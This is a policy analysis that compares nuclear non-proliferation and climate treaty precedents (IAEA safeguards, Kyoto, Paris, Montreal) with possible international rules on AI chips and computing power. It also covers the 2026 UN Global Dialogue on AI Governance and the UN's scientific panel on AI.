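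The 11th NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to fail. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that a single regional dispute had also caused deadlock in 2015 and 2022. The failure did not cancel any party's obligations under the treaty, and IAEA safeguards do not depend on a new consensus every five years. This is a considerable advantage of establishing binding rules and a permanent inspectorate before political relations deteriorate.

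### Safeguards measured in kilograms

IAEA inspectors use a threshold called a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. The threshold for plutonium is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, so the 8 kg threshold allows for some waste in manufacturing.

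A plant's operator keeps accounts much as a warehouse does:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 35 kg and ends with 103 kg. It should have 105 kg, so 2 kg, a quarter of a significant quantity, is missing. Inspectors test the operator's figures by weighing containers and taking samples, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody moves material between visits. For material that a state could quickly turn into a bomb, they aim to detect a loss within about a month.

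The method is less precise at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors then have to rely heavily on seals, cameras and more frequent stocktaking.

Accounts also omit any material that a state never declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional, voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access and lets them look for traces of nuclear material outside declared sites. Inspectors of AI hardware would have the same problem with data centres that a state did not declare.

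### The supplier group and the fuel bank

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, including China. Members agree by consensus on a list of sensitive goods and on conditions of sale. Since 1992 the most important condition has been that the buyer accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, though the group made an exception for India in 2008. As with the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group's guidelines are not a treaty, and each government issues its own licences.

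The Soviet Union was a founding member. Although it and the United States were aiming thousands of nuclear weapons at each other, neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Suppliers of AI hardware have no similar common interest, because the main purpose of American chip controls is to restrict China.

The IAEA also reassures buyers that they won't lose their fuel supply for political reasons. Since 2019 it has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The reserve can hold 90 tonnes, enough to fill one large power reactor. Governments and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private foundation, contributed about $150 million to it. A country that is complying with IAEA safeguards can buy fuel from the reserve at the market price if its normal supply fails in exceptional circumstances.

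The useful precedent for AI is that the IAEA decides whether to release the fuel under rules agreed in advance, so a donor cannot refuse a customer because of an unrelated dispute. A shared pool of chips run the same way would partly address the fear that a foreign government could cut off access, even if the chips were abroad. The host government could still seize them, as Kazakhstan could in theory seize the fuel it stores.

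### How the nuclear powers limited themselves

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their own weapons mostly through agreements with each other. In 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war, they set up a direct communication line. In 1972 they froze the number of their long-range missile launchers and restricted missile defences. Each side used satellites to check the other's compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

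By then the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, which made a balanced deal possible. Zaidi and Dafoe name equal power as one of the few conditions that might have changed the outcome in 1946. In 1987 the two sides went further and agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and allow inspectors on each other's territory. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty cut their long-range arsenals.

These treaties did subordinate each country to binding limits and, later, to inspection. But the two countries made the deals as equals and accepted the same limits, and neither gave an international body authority over its arsenal.

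The main exception is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom negotiated it among themselves, then opened it to every country. It bound those three as well as the other countries that joined, but France and China refused to sign. A rule on AI hardware could also grow from a small negotiation into a multilateral treaty, but it would have to start with limits that both leading powers wanted. The 1963 ban appealed to the United States and the Soviet Union partly because they could continue testing underground.

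Reciprocal deals last only while both sides want them. New START, the successor to the 1991 treaty, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range weapons each (Drozdenko 2026, *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*). Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Five months before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, Russia offered to keep to the limits for another year, but without verification. Trump told a reporter this sounded like a good idea but apparently did not reply to Russia before the treaty expired, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

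No binding limits on American and Russian arsenals have replaced it. On 19 November 2026, when Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Shenzhen, they also met Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limits. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said the statement contained no ambitious goals.

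China's position helps explain the lack of progress. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has less reason to accept a limit because it has over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have over 5,000. Trump said that when he asks Chinese officials to stop building weapons, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 of his own. China would probably respond similarly to a request to freeze AI hardware at present levels.

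### Are chips like uranium?

Chips and bomb material are both physical objects that only a few sophisticated plants can make. But a bomb-maker has to remove plutonium from a civilian plant, which leaves a gap in the plant's records. A company can switch a chip from medical research to a dangerous training run without moving it. Counting chips would therefore be a reasonable basis for rules on how many a state owns, but a poor basis for rules on how it uses them.

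Enrichment levels also help distinguish civilian from military uses of uranium. Most power reactors use uranium with 3–5% uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90%. AI chips have no physical property that separates peaceful from military use. A bomb maker also needs physical possession of the plutonium, whereas people can use a chip from another continent and copy the model it produces.

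Chips are easier to control than plutonium in one respect, because hidden chips fall behind within a few years and their owner needs a new supply to keep up with the leading developers. A hidden stock of plutonium stays dangerous almost indefinitely, since its main isotope has a half-life of about 24,000 years.

That advantage disappears if the rule concerns a fixed level of AI ability. The IAEA has used 8 kg and 25 kg for decades because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. The number of chips needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling as algorithms improve, so inspectors would have to keep lowering their significant quantity, and each change would need political agreement.

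Countries would give up more civilian benefits by limiting AI hardware than by giving up nuclear weapons. Between 1943 and 1951, the period Zaidi and Dafoe study, nuclear energy's economic value was unclear and few places used it, while AI is already a major commercial technology. A low cap on chips would also rule out some peaceful uses of AI, whereas a country could give up nuclear weapons and still have nuclear power.

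Private ownership is a weaker objection. Governments controlled and funded early nuclear technology, whereas companies own most AI hardware. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) warns that bodies like the UN are often poorly suited to working directly with private companies, but a treaty does not require them to do so. Power companies own Japan's nuclear reactors, and IAEA inspectors visit those reactors because Japan accepted safeguards and made them binding in national law. Private ownership is more of a political problem, since AI companies can lobby against a treaty that would reduce their profits.

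Nuclear weapons had also caused a visible catastrophe, and AI has not caused one on that scale. Hiroshima and Nagasaki made radical proposals respectable, but they did not produce an agreement in 1946. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to narrower measures that both could accept quickly. The AI incidents of 2026 seem to have had a similar but smaller effect, leading Trump and Xi to agree to an incident channel. A worse incident might increase the demand for rules, but it would not necessarily settle who has to disarm first.

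The small number of chip suppliers favours AI controls. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* observed that rich uranium deposits occur in relatively few places, and the most advanced chips come from even fewer. TSMC alone makes almost all of them. *Silicon Sovereigns* contrasts AI with nuclear energy partly because nuclear energy depends on specific, unevenly distributed materials. This difference is a good objection to treating algorithms like uranium, but it is much less convincing for hardware.

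Perhaps the most important difference is that a state can have enough nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that more weapons add little once a state can survive an attack and retaliate. Trump made a cruder version of this point in Shenzhen when he said, "You only need about ten". A state can therefore accept a limit on them and still feel safe. AI has no obvious point at which more computing power stops being useful, so a state would find it harder to decide what limit it could accept.

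### Chips for peace

Despite these differences, some researchers want to copy the NPT's exchange of access for restraint. Cullen O'Keefe of LawAI proposed "Chips for Peace" in 2024. Member states would regulate their own frontier AI development, share the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use tools such as export controls to stop non-members from undercutting them.

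The plan's main attraction is that it would give countries without hardware a reason to support safety rules. Those countries have asked for access at the UN and are much less interested in a treaty that only restricts what they may build. Suppliers could also withhold access from a member that broke its promises. Other supporters of the nuclear analogy emphasise that an agreement need not be ambitious at first. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* points out that the American and Soviet limits of the 1970s did not reduce arsenals much but prepared the way for treaties that did.

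Access can spread the abilities that the rules are supposed to contain. India's 1974 nuclear test used technology supplied for peaceful use, and exporters tightened their conditions only after the test. A chips-for-peace agreement would need safeguards in place before deliveries began, covering customers who use the chips remotely as well as the buyer.

The exchange also works best for countries that are not leading in AI. Kenya would give up almost nothing by accepting a ban on very large training runs, because it lacks the hardware to do one. The United States and China would give up far more, and an offer of shared computing time would not persuade them because they already have most of the computing power. They would need a reciprocal deal with each other, like those that limited American and Soviet missiles.

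O'Keefe's plan could begin without China, as a club of the United States and its allies. It would resemble Pax Silica with stricter obligations, and Beijing would probably distrust it. The NPT avoided this problem because the two rival superpowers negotiated the central text together and both wanted other countries to obey it. A treaty on AI hardware built on the same basis would require Washington and Beijing to decide that the spread of dangerous AI to others threatened them both, and then to persuade everyone else to accept rules they had written.

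## The climate precedent

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five members keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest. Climate negotiators wanted every country to join on friendlier terms, and they achieved this by asking little of most members and, since 2015, letting each set its own target. The approach looks attractive for AI hardware because a government that chooses its own obligations accepts no outside control over its chips.

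### Different duties for rich and poor countries

Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in May 1992. The United States was the first industrialised country to ratify it, and every country eventually signed, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the treaty. Members promised to work towards a safe level of greenhouse gases, but the treaty did not cap anyone's emissions.

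Article 3 of the UN climate convention gives countries "common but differentiated responsibilities" (UNFCCC, *Full Text of the Convention*). All countries have a duty to protect the climate, but developed countries should "take the lead". The preamble notes that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, while emissions per person in developing countries were still fairly low (United Nations, 1992).

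The convention applied this principle through a fixed list, Annex I, which named the developed countries and the former Soviet bloc. China, India, Brazil and South Korea were among the countries with lighter duties. China became the world's largest emitter in the mid-2000s but kept its lighter duties.

A rule on compute could avoid this problem by basing each state's duties on its measured hardware. For example, the heavier duties might apply to any state with more than 1% of the world's AI compute, with the shares recalculated every two years. China would then have the heavier duties from the start, and would probably object, since it presents itself as a developing country.

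### The Senate's refusal and the Kyoto Protocol

In 1995 the convention's members agreed to negotiate new limits for Annex I countries only. Before the talks ended, the US Senate passed *S. Res. 98* (1997), which said the United States should not sign any agreement that limited Annex I emissions without setting new commitments for developing countries in the same period, or any that would seriously harm the American economy. The vote was 95–0, as recorded in Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205* (1997). The resolution was only advisory, but a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so the White House knew the Senate would reject such a treaty.

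The senators' climate argument was reasonable, because emissions in developing countries were rising fast and could cancel out cuts elsewhere. They also worried about jobs and trade, the concern about relative gains that Grieco described. In a negotiation over chips, both sides could make the same complaint. American senators would reject a cap that exempted China, and Beijing would reject one that left the United States with seven times as much hardware.

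Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997 without meeting the US Senate's conditions. It required developed countries to cut their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels, on average, between 2008 and 2012. President Bill Clinton's administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a penalty of 30% of the shortfall. Canada was heading for a large shortfall and withdrew in 2011, before the penalty could apply.

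The American refusal also delayed the protocol for everyone else. Kyoto could take effect only after ratification by countries that produced 55% of Annex I emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36%, so the other countries needed Russia, which did not ratify until late 2004. A similar clause in a compute treaty would give the United States a veto if the threshold were above about 28%, because it has about 72% of AI hardware.

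### Self-set pledges under the Paris Agreement

Governments tried to negotiate a broader deal at Copenhagen in December 2009, at the end of a two-year process described in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009), but failed to agree on a treaty. The leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa instead settled the main terms of a short political text, the Copenhagen Accord. Several governments that were not part of those talks objected, so the conference only "took note" of the accord. But the accord introduced a new method, in which countries listed targets they had chosen themselves.

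The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* turned this method into a permanent system in 2015, usually called pledge-and-review:

1. **Pledge.** Every five years, each country submits a plan for its emissions that should go further than its last one.
2. **Report.** Countries regularly publish their emissions and their progress, with more flexibility for developing countries that need it.
3. **Review.** Technical experts examine the reports and identify areas for improvement.
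4. **Stocktake.** Every five years, all members assess their combined progress, which should inform the next pledges.

The Paris Agreement legally requires countries to set climate targets and report on their progress, but not to meet the targets. Article 13 requires the reporting system to be "non-intrusive, non-punitive" and respectful of national sovereignty. A committee promotes compliance, but it cannot punish a country for missing its target.

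American law helped produce this design. On the last day in Paris, US negotiators noticed that the draft said developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets. They insisted on "should", because a binding target might have required a vote in the Senate. President Barack Obama could then join on his own authority, and later presidents could also withdraw without the Senate's approval.

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the UN projected about 3 to 3.5°C of warming this century. The UN's October 2026 report projects 2.6°C if countries other than the United States keep their pledges, according to *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026). That is still far above the goal of "well below" 2°C, and 0.3°C higher than the comparable estimate a year earlier. The agreement does not deserve all the credit for the improvement since 2015,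 because solar panels and batteries also became much cheaper over that period.

### Where the American withdrawals stand

President Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in November 2020, and President Biden brought it back in three months later. Trump gave notice of withdrawal again on 27 January 2025, and the United States has been outside the agreement since 27 January 2026, the exit date given in the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2025).

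The United States gave notice on 27 February 2026 that it was leaving the 1992 climate convention, and it remains a member until its withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2026). No other country has announced that it would leave. The New Arab's *Trump withdraws US from key climate treaty, deepening pullback* reports that the White House had included the convention in a list of 66 organisations and treaties it was leaving, and that Treasury Secretary Bessent announced an immediate exit from the Green Climate Fund.

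A later president who wanted to return to the Paris Agreement would have to rejoin the convention first, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) explains. Resources' *If/Then* describes rejoining as easy under international law, though it raises legal questions within the United States.

Weak obligations helped bring the United States into international climate agreements but did not keep it there. The Paris Agreement let the country choose its own target, and Trump still withdrew. His administration would probably be no more committed to a compute agreement with weak obligations, because it objects to global governance of AI in principle. Climate agreements can continue without the United States, since other countries produce most of the world's emissions, but a compute agreement without it would cover little more than a quarter of the hardware.

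Universal membership also makes it easy to block decisions. COP31, the annual UN climate summit, ended in Antalya on 22 November 2026 without agreement on its main text. The European Union, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected a draft that had no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026) put most of the blame on the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, and report that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weak promises on finance. About 80 countries signed up to a target for electricity use outside the formal talks, where they did not need other countries' consent.

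### The $100 billion promise

The closest climate precedent for a promise to share hardware is developed countries' promise of finance. In the *Copenhagen Accord*, they committed to jointly mobilizing $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. They met the goal two years late, when the total rose from $89.6 billion in 2021 to $115.9 billion in 2022, according to the OECD's *Developed countries materially surpassed their USD 100 billion climate finance commitment* (2024). The OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) reports a total of $136.7 billion for 2024.

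| | Amount a year | Who would provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen promise, 2009 | $100 billion by 2020 | Developed countries, from public and private sources |
| Developing countries' request, 2024 | $1.3 trillion, including about $600 billion in grants or cheap loans | Developed countries |
| Their late counter-offer, 2024 | $500 billion | Developed countries |
| Baku goal, 2024 | $300 billion by 2035 | Developed countries "taking the lead" |
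| Wider Baku goal, 2024 | $1.3 trillion by 2035 | All public and private sources |

Mongabay India (2024) reports the original request, and Down To Earth's *COP29 Coverage* reports the counter-offer. At the summit in Baku, negotiators kept the $1.3 trillion figure but made it a goal for everyone, according to UN Climate Change's *COP29 UN Climate Conference Agrees to Triple Finance to Developing Countries* (2024). Nigeria called the $300 billion "a joke", and India complained that the summit's president had declared the goal adopted while ignoring countries that wanted to speak, according to Business Standard.

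Even that goal now looks difficult. *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026) reports that developed countries have publicly pledged $11.7 billion a year for the next few years, down from about $40 billion. Part of the fall may be temporary, because Germany, France and Japan have not yet announced new plans. Nobody expects a pledge from the United States.

The total is also less generous than it sounds. It includes private investment that public money helped attract, and most of the public part consists of loans, according to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*. Low-income countries received only $9.6 billion of the 2024 total, about 7%.

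A promise of shared computing power could go wrong in the same ways as climate finance. If rich countries promised it jointly, none of them would be responsible for a shortfall. They might count discounted cloud contracts, or even ordinary sales, as sharing. The machines would probably go to middle-income countries with reliable electricity and trained engineers. Late delivery would do more damage than it did with climate finance, because chips lose value quickly. A useful promise would therefore give each donor its own share and deadline, and state the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, the price and who qualifies.

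Still, the $100 billion figure was useful because it let the OECD measure the shortfall every year and gave developing countries a specific amount to demand. Donors eventually reached it. None of the UN's proposals on AI capacity has produced a comparable commitment.

### Why the Montreal Protocol worked better

The 1987 Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer, mainly by phasing out CFCs, gases once used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. Every UN member has joined, and countries have eliminated almost all production of the gases it first targeted. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett explains why the Montreal Protocol succeeded and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change failed.

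Cheap substitutes were one reason. Companies could replace CFCs at modest cost, and large producers such as DuPont expected to sell the replacements.

The protocol also banned members from trading CFCs, and some products containing them, with nonmembers. As more countries joined, nonmembers lost more customers and suppliers, and factories gained less by moving abroad to escape the rules. In terms of the two-state game, the ban changed a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, because each country did better by joining once enough others had.

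Finally, the leading power, the United States, would have gained even by acting alone. American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion. They put the benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, at about $1.4 trillion even if no other country made cuts. Washington still wanted a treaty because the estimated benefits rose to $3.6 trillion if other countries made cuts too.

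The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a special fund paid their additional costs. This was also differentiated responsibility, but it delayed their obligations, whereas Kyoto exempted them.

A cap on AI hardware meets few of Barrett's conditions. Developers have no cheap substitute for computing power. Better algorithms reduce the amount needed for a given task, but developers tend to use the freed capacity for more capable models. Because few suppliers make advanced chips, trade measures could put strong pressure on most countries, but they would put little on the United States, which controls much of the supply. The United States would see a benefit in limiting its own hardware only if it believed its own training runs were a serious danger regardless of what China did.

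A standard for secure chips is a better candidate. If location checks and tamper-resistant records added little to the price, chips with these features could cheaply replace chips without them. Producers could refuse to sell anything else, and the United States would benefit from less smuggling even if no other country took part. The difficulty is China, which already treats American tracking proposals as a security threat, though it might accept devices that both countries had designed and inspected.

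### What pledge-and-review on compute would contain

An agreement on computing power modeled on the Paris Agreement could call for each state to report annually on three subjects and make a pledge about the third.

| Subject | What the state would report | How others could check |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Total AI compute on its territory, and every site above 10 megawatts | Satellite images and chip sales records |
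| Large training runs | The number above 10²⁶ FLOP, and which companies carried them out | Mostly the companies' own records |
| Sharing | Chip-hours supplied to other countries, with the type of chip and the price | The recipients' records |

The sharing pledge would be the easiest part to check, because recipients would know what they had received and would have reason to complain about a shortfall. Even a small pledge could be valuable. If the United States has 72% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counted, 0.1% of its capacity is about 12,300 chips. These could supply 108 million chip-hours a year, 43 times Gitau's estimate of African demand. At $3 an hour, the US government could rent that much from American companies for about $320 million a year.

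The reports on capacity and training are harder to justify by analogy with climate change. Greenhouse gases gradually harm everyone, including the country that emits them, and a country that cuts more than it promised helps all the others. Computing power, by contrast, directly benefits its owner. A state that builds less than its rival may fall behind, and one that learns how far behind it is may build faster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found this danger in their model of an AI race.

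Paris also gives reviewers a common goal, so they can add up the pledges and compare the result with 2°C of warming. Governments have not agreed on a safe amount of computing power, so reviewers could judge whether a country's report was accurate but not whether the country was doing enough. Since each government would write its own pledge, some would promise only what they already planned to do. Washington could, for instance, try to present its AI export programme as its contribution.

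Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. A national emissions total reveals little about a country's armed forces, yet Kyoto's negotiators left emissions from multilateral military operations out of national totals. Reports on data centres could expose military work and possible targets, and governments would be more reluctant to publish reports that were more useful to other countries. To reduce the risk, states could publish their figures a year late and in broad bands, and leave out military sites. But armed forces also use commercial data centres, and a band such as one to two million H100-equivalents would add little to Epoch AI's existing estimate for China.

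Pledge-and-review is therefore a reasonable model for an access rule and a possible starting point for disclosure, but a poor model for a limit rule, because a state that fears its rival needs more than a pledge the rival can revise or abandon. Its main political advantage is that it doesn't require states to subordinate themselves, which removes one American objection. The Trump administration might still refuse to make pledges at the UN.

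### Is the climate science panel a good model for AI?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. Its authors, mostly unpaid scientists, review published research instead of doing their own. They state how confident they are in their main findings, and government delegates then approve the summary line by line.

This approval makes it hard for governments to dismiss the findings later, and it has helped keep arguments about basic science out of the negotiations. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, provided much of the scientific basis for the 1992 convention. But approval also gives every government a chance to weaken the summary, and it does not guarantee lasting support. The United States had approved the IPCC's reports for decades, but in January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the country was leaving the panel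 too.

The IPCC also works far too slowly for AI. Its full assessments take five to seven years, and even a two-year-old report would leave out several generations of models. The UN's AI Panel works faster, with a first report in July 2026 and a brief in November.

Climate scientists can study public temperature records, satellite data and ice cores, but much of the best evidence about advanced AI is inside companies. A body that reviews only published papers would learn about dangerous abilities late, and sometimes only after a company chose to disclose them. AI researchers also disagree far more about future risks than climate scientists do about the causes of warming, so a summary that every government could accept might leave out the most important warnings.

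The AI Panel would benefit from copying the IPCC's separation of science from negotiation and its practice of stating how confident it is in its findings. For the technical work, the Montreal Protocol's technology panel is a more suitable model. It includes experts from industry, who could tell governments which substitutes for CFCs were ready and what they would cost. A similar group for AI could assess chip tracking, power meters and other ways to verify an agreement. Its industry members would have conflicts of interest, so the group would need strict disclosure rules and enough independent engineers to challenge the companies' claims.

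## The UN Global Dialogue: mandate, first session and votes

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance cannot adopt decisions on behalf of governments, unlike the UN's climate summits, which can do so for every member of the climate treaties. The General Assembly created the Dialogue and the Panel in resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. Fifteen months later, governments split 79 to 57 over another text that dealt partly with the same two bodies.

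### What resolution 79/325 allows

The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), is only four pages long. It describes the Dialogue as a platform for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share what they have learned, within narrow limits:

- **Scope.** Both bodies deal only with civilian AI.
- **Time.** The Dialogue meets once a year for at most two days, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside a UN event that is taking place anyway.
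- **Money.** UN staff must support both bodies from existing resources. Governments, companies and foundations may add voluntary contributions, for example to pay for delegates from developing countries to travel.
- **Output.** Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of each session.

Governments do not have to approve the summary, and it does not commit them to anything. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must also try to get governments to agree on common understandings before the Global Digital Compact review in September 2027.

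The Dialogue covers only civilian AI. According to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of the opening session in Geneva, Guterres told delegates that AI "does not respect that line" between civilian and military use, and that the same models and chips were already in use on battlefields. Excluding military AI would make it hard for the forum to design a rule limiting compute, because a state could avoid a cap by calling a data centre military. The exclusion does much less harm to a rule on access to compute, since nobody is asking for a share of military computers.

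The resolution mentions computing once, in a list of seven subjects for discussion. It comes under capacity gaps, which includes helping developing countries "build capacity in high-performance computing and related skills". High-performance computing is an older term for work on supercomputers and similar machines. The resolution therefore puts access rules clearly on the agenda, but it sets no amount or deadline and names no donor.

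The resolution does not mention chips, data centres or training runs. But its list of subjects is not exhaustive and includes the transparency and accountability of AI systems, so a delegate could reasonably propose a disclosure rule, though the Dialogue could only discuss it.

### What changed in the negotiations

Two United Nations drafts, one from June 2025 and one dated 17 July 2025, show how governments arrived at this text. Both are titled *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*.

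| | June draft | 17 July draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Not mentioned, only "capacity gaps" | Capacity in high-performance computing for developing countries | Same as July |
| Military AI | No explicit exclusion, though the draft notes that the Compact is non-military | Excluded | Excluded |
| Contribution to the 2027 review | A chapter on AI governance | Negotiations on a declaration, which companies and other groups could also endorse | Consultations to agree on common understandings |
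| Panel members | No limit per country | At most two with the same affiliation | At most two with the same nationality or affiliation |
| Future of both bodies | The Assembly "shall" review them | The Assembly "may" decide whether they continue | Same as July |

Developing countries gained the reference to computing, probably because they had demanded help with capacity. But Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

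The largest retreat in the drafts was the change in the outcome from a declaration to common understandings. A declaration is a formal text that governments negotiate and then adopt or endorse, while common understandings could be a few paragraphs in almost any form. The drafts do not show which governments wanted the weaker version.

Removing the invitation for others to endorse the text also set back any rule on compute, because companies own most AI hardware. Under the July draft, a chipmaker or cloud provider could have endorsed a declaration alongside governments. The endorsement would not have been legally binding, but critics could have held the company to it.

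### The Panel's "non-prescriptive" task

Resolution 79/325 asks the Panel for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, with shorter briefs when its members think they are necessary. The IPCC works under a similar formula. The experts may describe a problem and the likely effects of different policies, but they leave the choice to governments. For example, the Panel could report that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be very hard to hide, but it could not recommend that figure as a legal ceiling.

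The Panel also has to work from existing research. It has no power to demand records from companies or states, so its figures can only be as good as what others have published. That is why the estimate of national computing power that delegates heard in Geneva was sixteen months old.

Guterres selected the 40 members after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them as a group. They serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. Lederer's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that two are American and two are Chinese, the most the resolution allows. The limit stops the countries with the most hardware from dominating the Panel, but it also excludes many of the people who know most about how that hardware works.

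Unlike the IPCC, the Panel does not need governments to approve its summary. Its co-chairs may brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, and governments can comment at those briefings. The United Kingdom asked the Panel's members to publish their procedures for weighing evidence and handling disagreements.

According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026, they met in person for the first time in Madrid in April, and they released a preliminary report on 1 July. The report's main warning, as summarised by the IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, was that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. The panel had less than five months, which was enough time to collect published evidence but hardly enough to settle disputes among 40 people from very different fields.

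### Two days in Geneva

The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026, just before the UN's annual AI for Good summit. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 other organisations. Sources differ on the number of participants. CADE gives more than 3,000, one of the co-chairs said nearly 4,000, and *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, gives more than 4,200.

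The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting. Estonia's Rein Tammsaar told delegates that the aim was to understand their differences better and find areas of agreement, rather than to eliminate the differences. The discussions had four themes:

1. The opportunities and wider effects of AI.
2. Gaps in access and capacity between countries.
3. Safe and trustworthy AI, and how different national rules can work together.
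4. Human rights, transparency and human oversight.

Many contributors besides the governments that usually lead such talks took part in the preparations. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society groups sent more than any other kind of participant. Aneja and Gupta work at Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research organisation.

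Tanner and colleagues report that the United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke at the Dialogue. But an adviser cannot commit a government to much, and ministers from other countries had no American counterpart with whom to discuss hardware. Aneja and Gupta write of the "absence of the United States", though their later description of a decision to stay outside the Dialogue or on its edge is more accurate.

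### What delegates heard about compute

In his opening speech, Guterres warned that a few companies and countries held the computing power, data and talent behind the most advanced systems, and that this concentration would become harder to undo with time. Private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the previous year. He called public investment in AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison.

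He promised to send the General Assembly recommendations for his proposed Global Fund on AI, which would pay for skills, data and "affordable computing power", but he did not name any donors.

Another of his proposals came closer to a disclosure rule. Two weeks earlier he had launched an AI Environmental Transparency Initiative, which asks every major AI company to publish the carbon, water and land footprint of its systems and to run all its data centres on renewable energy by 2030. The purpose is environmental, but the figures could also help people estimate how many chips a data centre holds. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, a data centre that draws 100 megawatts could run about 71,000 of them. But this estimate would require figures for each site, and a company could meet the request with one total for all its operations. The initiative is also voluntary, and Guterres acknowledged that only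 a few companies had taken first steps.

Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica gave the most specific speech on the concentration of computing power, citing the American and Chinese shares. She argued that a concentration of infrastructure "becomes concentration of evidence", according to the United Nations transcript. Testing an advanced model takes a lot of computing power, so the countries and companies that have it also influence which risks researchers measure, which tests others accept and which languages the tests cover.

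This is a better argument for shared compute than a general appeal to fairness because it is tied to a specific use. A government that wants to check a foreign model in its own languages needs machines to run the tests, though far fewer than it would need to train the model. It also needs access to the model, which the developer may refuse.

Bogantes Zamora wanted countries to agree on common terms, risk categories and formats for incident reports, so that one country could interpret another's safety tests. She did not ask anyone to limit or report hardware. Her co-chair for the session, Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and non-profit organisations, asked for private developers to disclose more and for outside experts to verify what they disclose. Both spoke mainly about AI models and how organisations use them.

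Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, explained why the organisation was not aiming for a single set of rules. He called the Dialogue a "horizontal" platform and said that the multilateral model of the 1950s worked well in some fields but did not suit AI. The IAEA, which opened in 1957, is an example of that model. Gill's approach makes the Dialogue less threatening to Washington, since no country would have to submit to a higher authority, but it also leaves the Dialogue without the powers that a limit on hardware would require.

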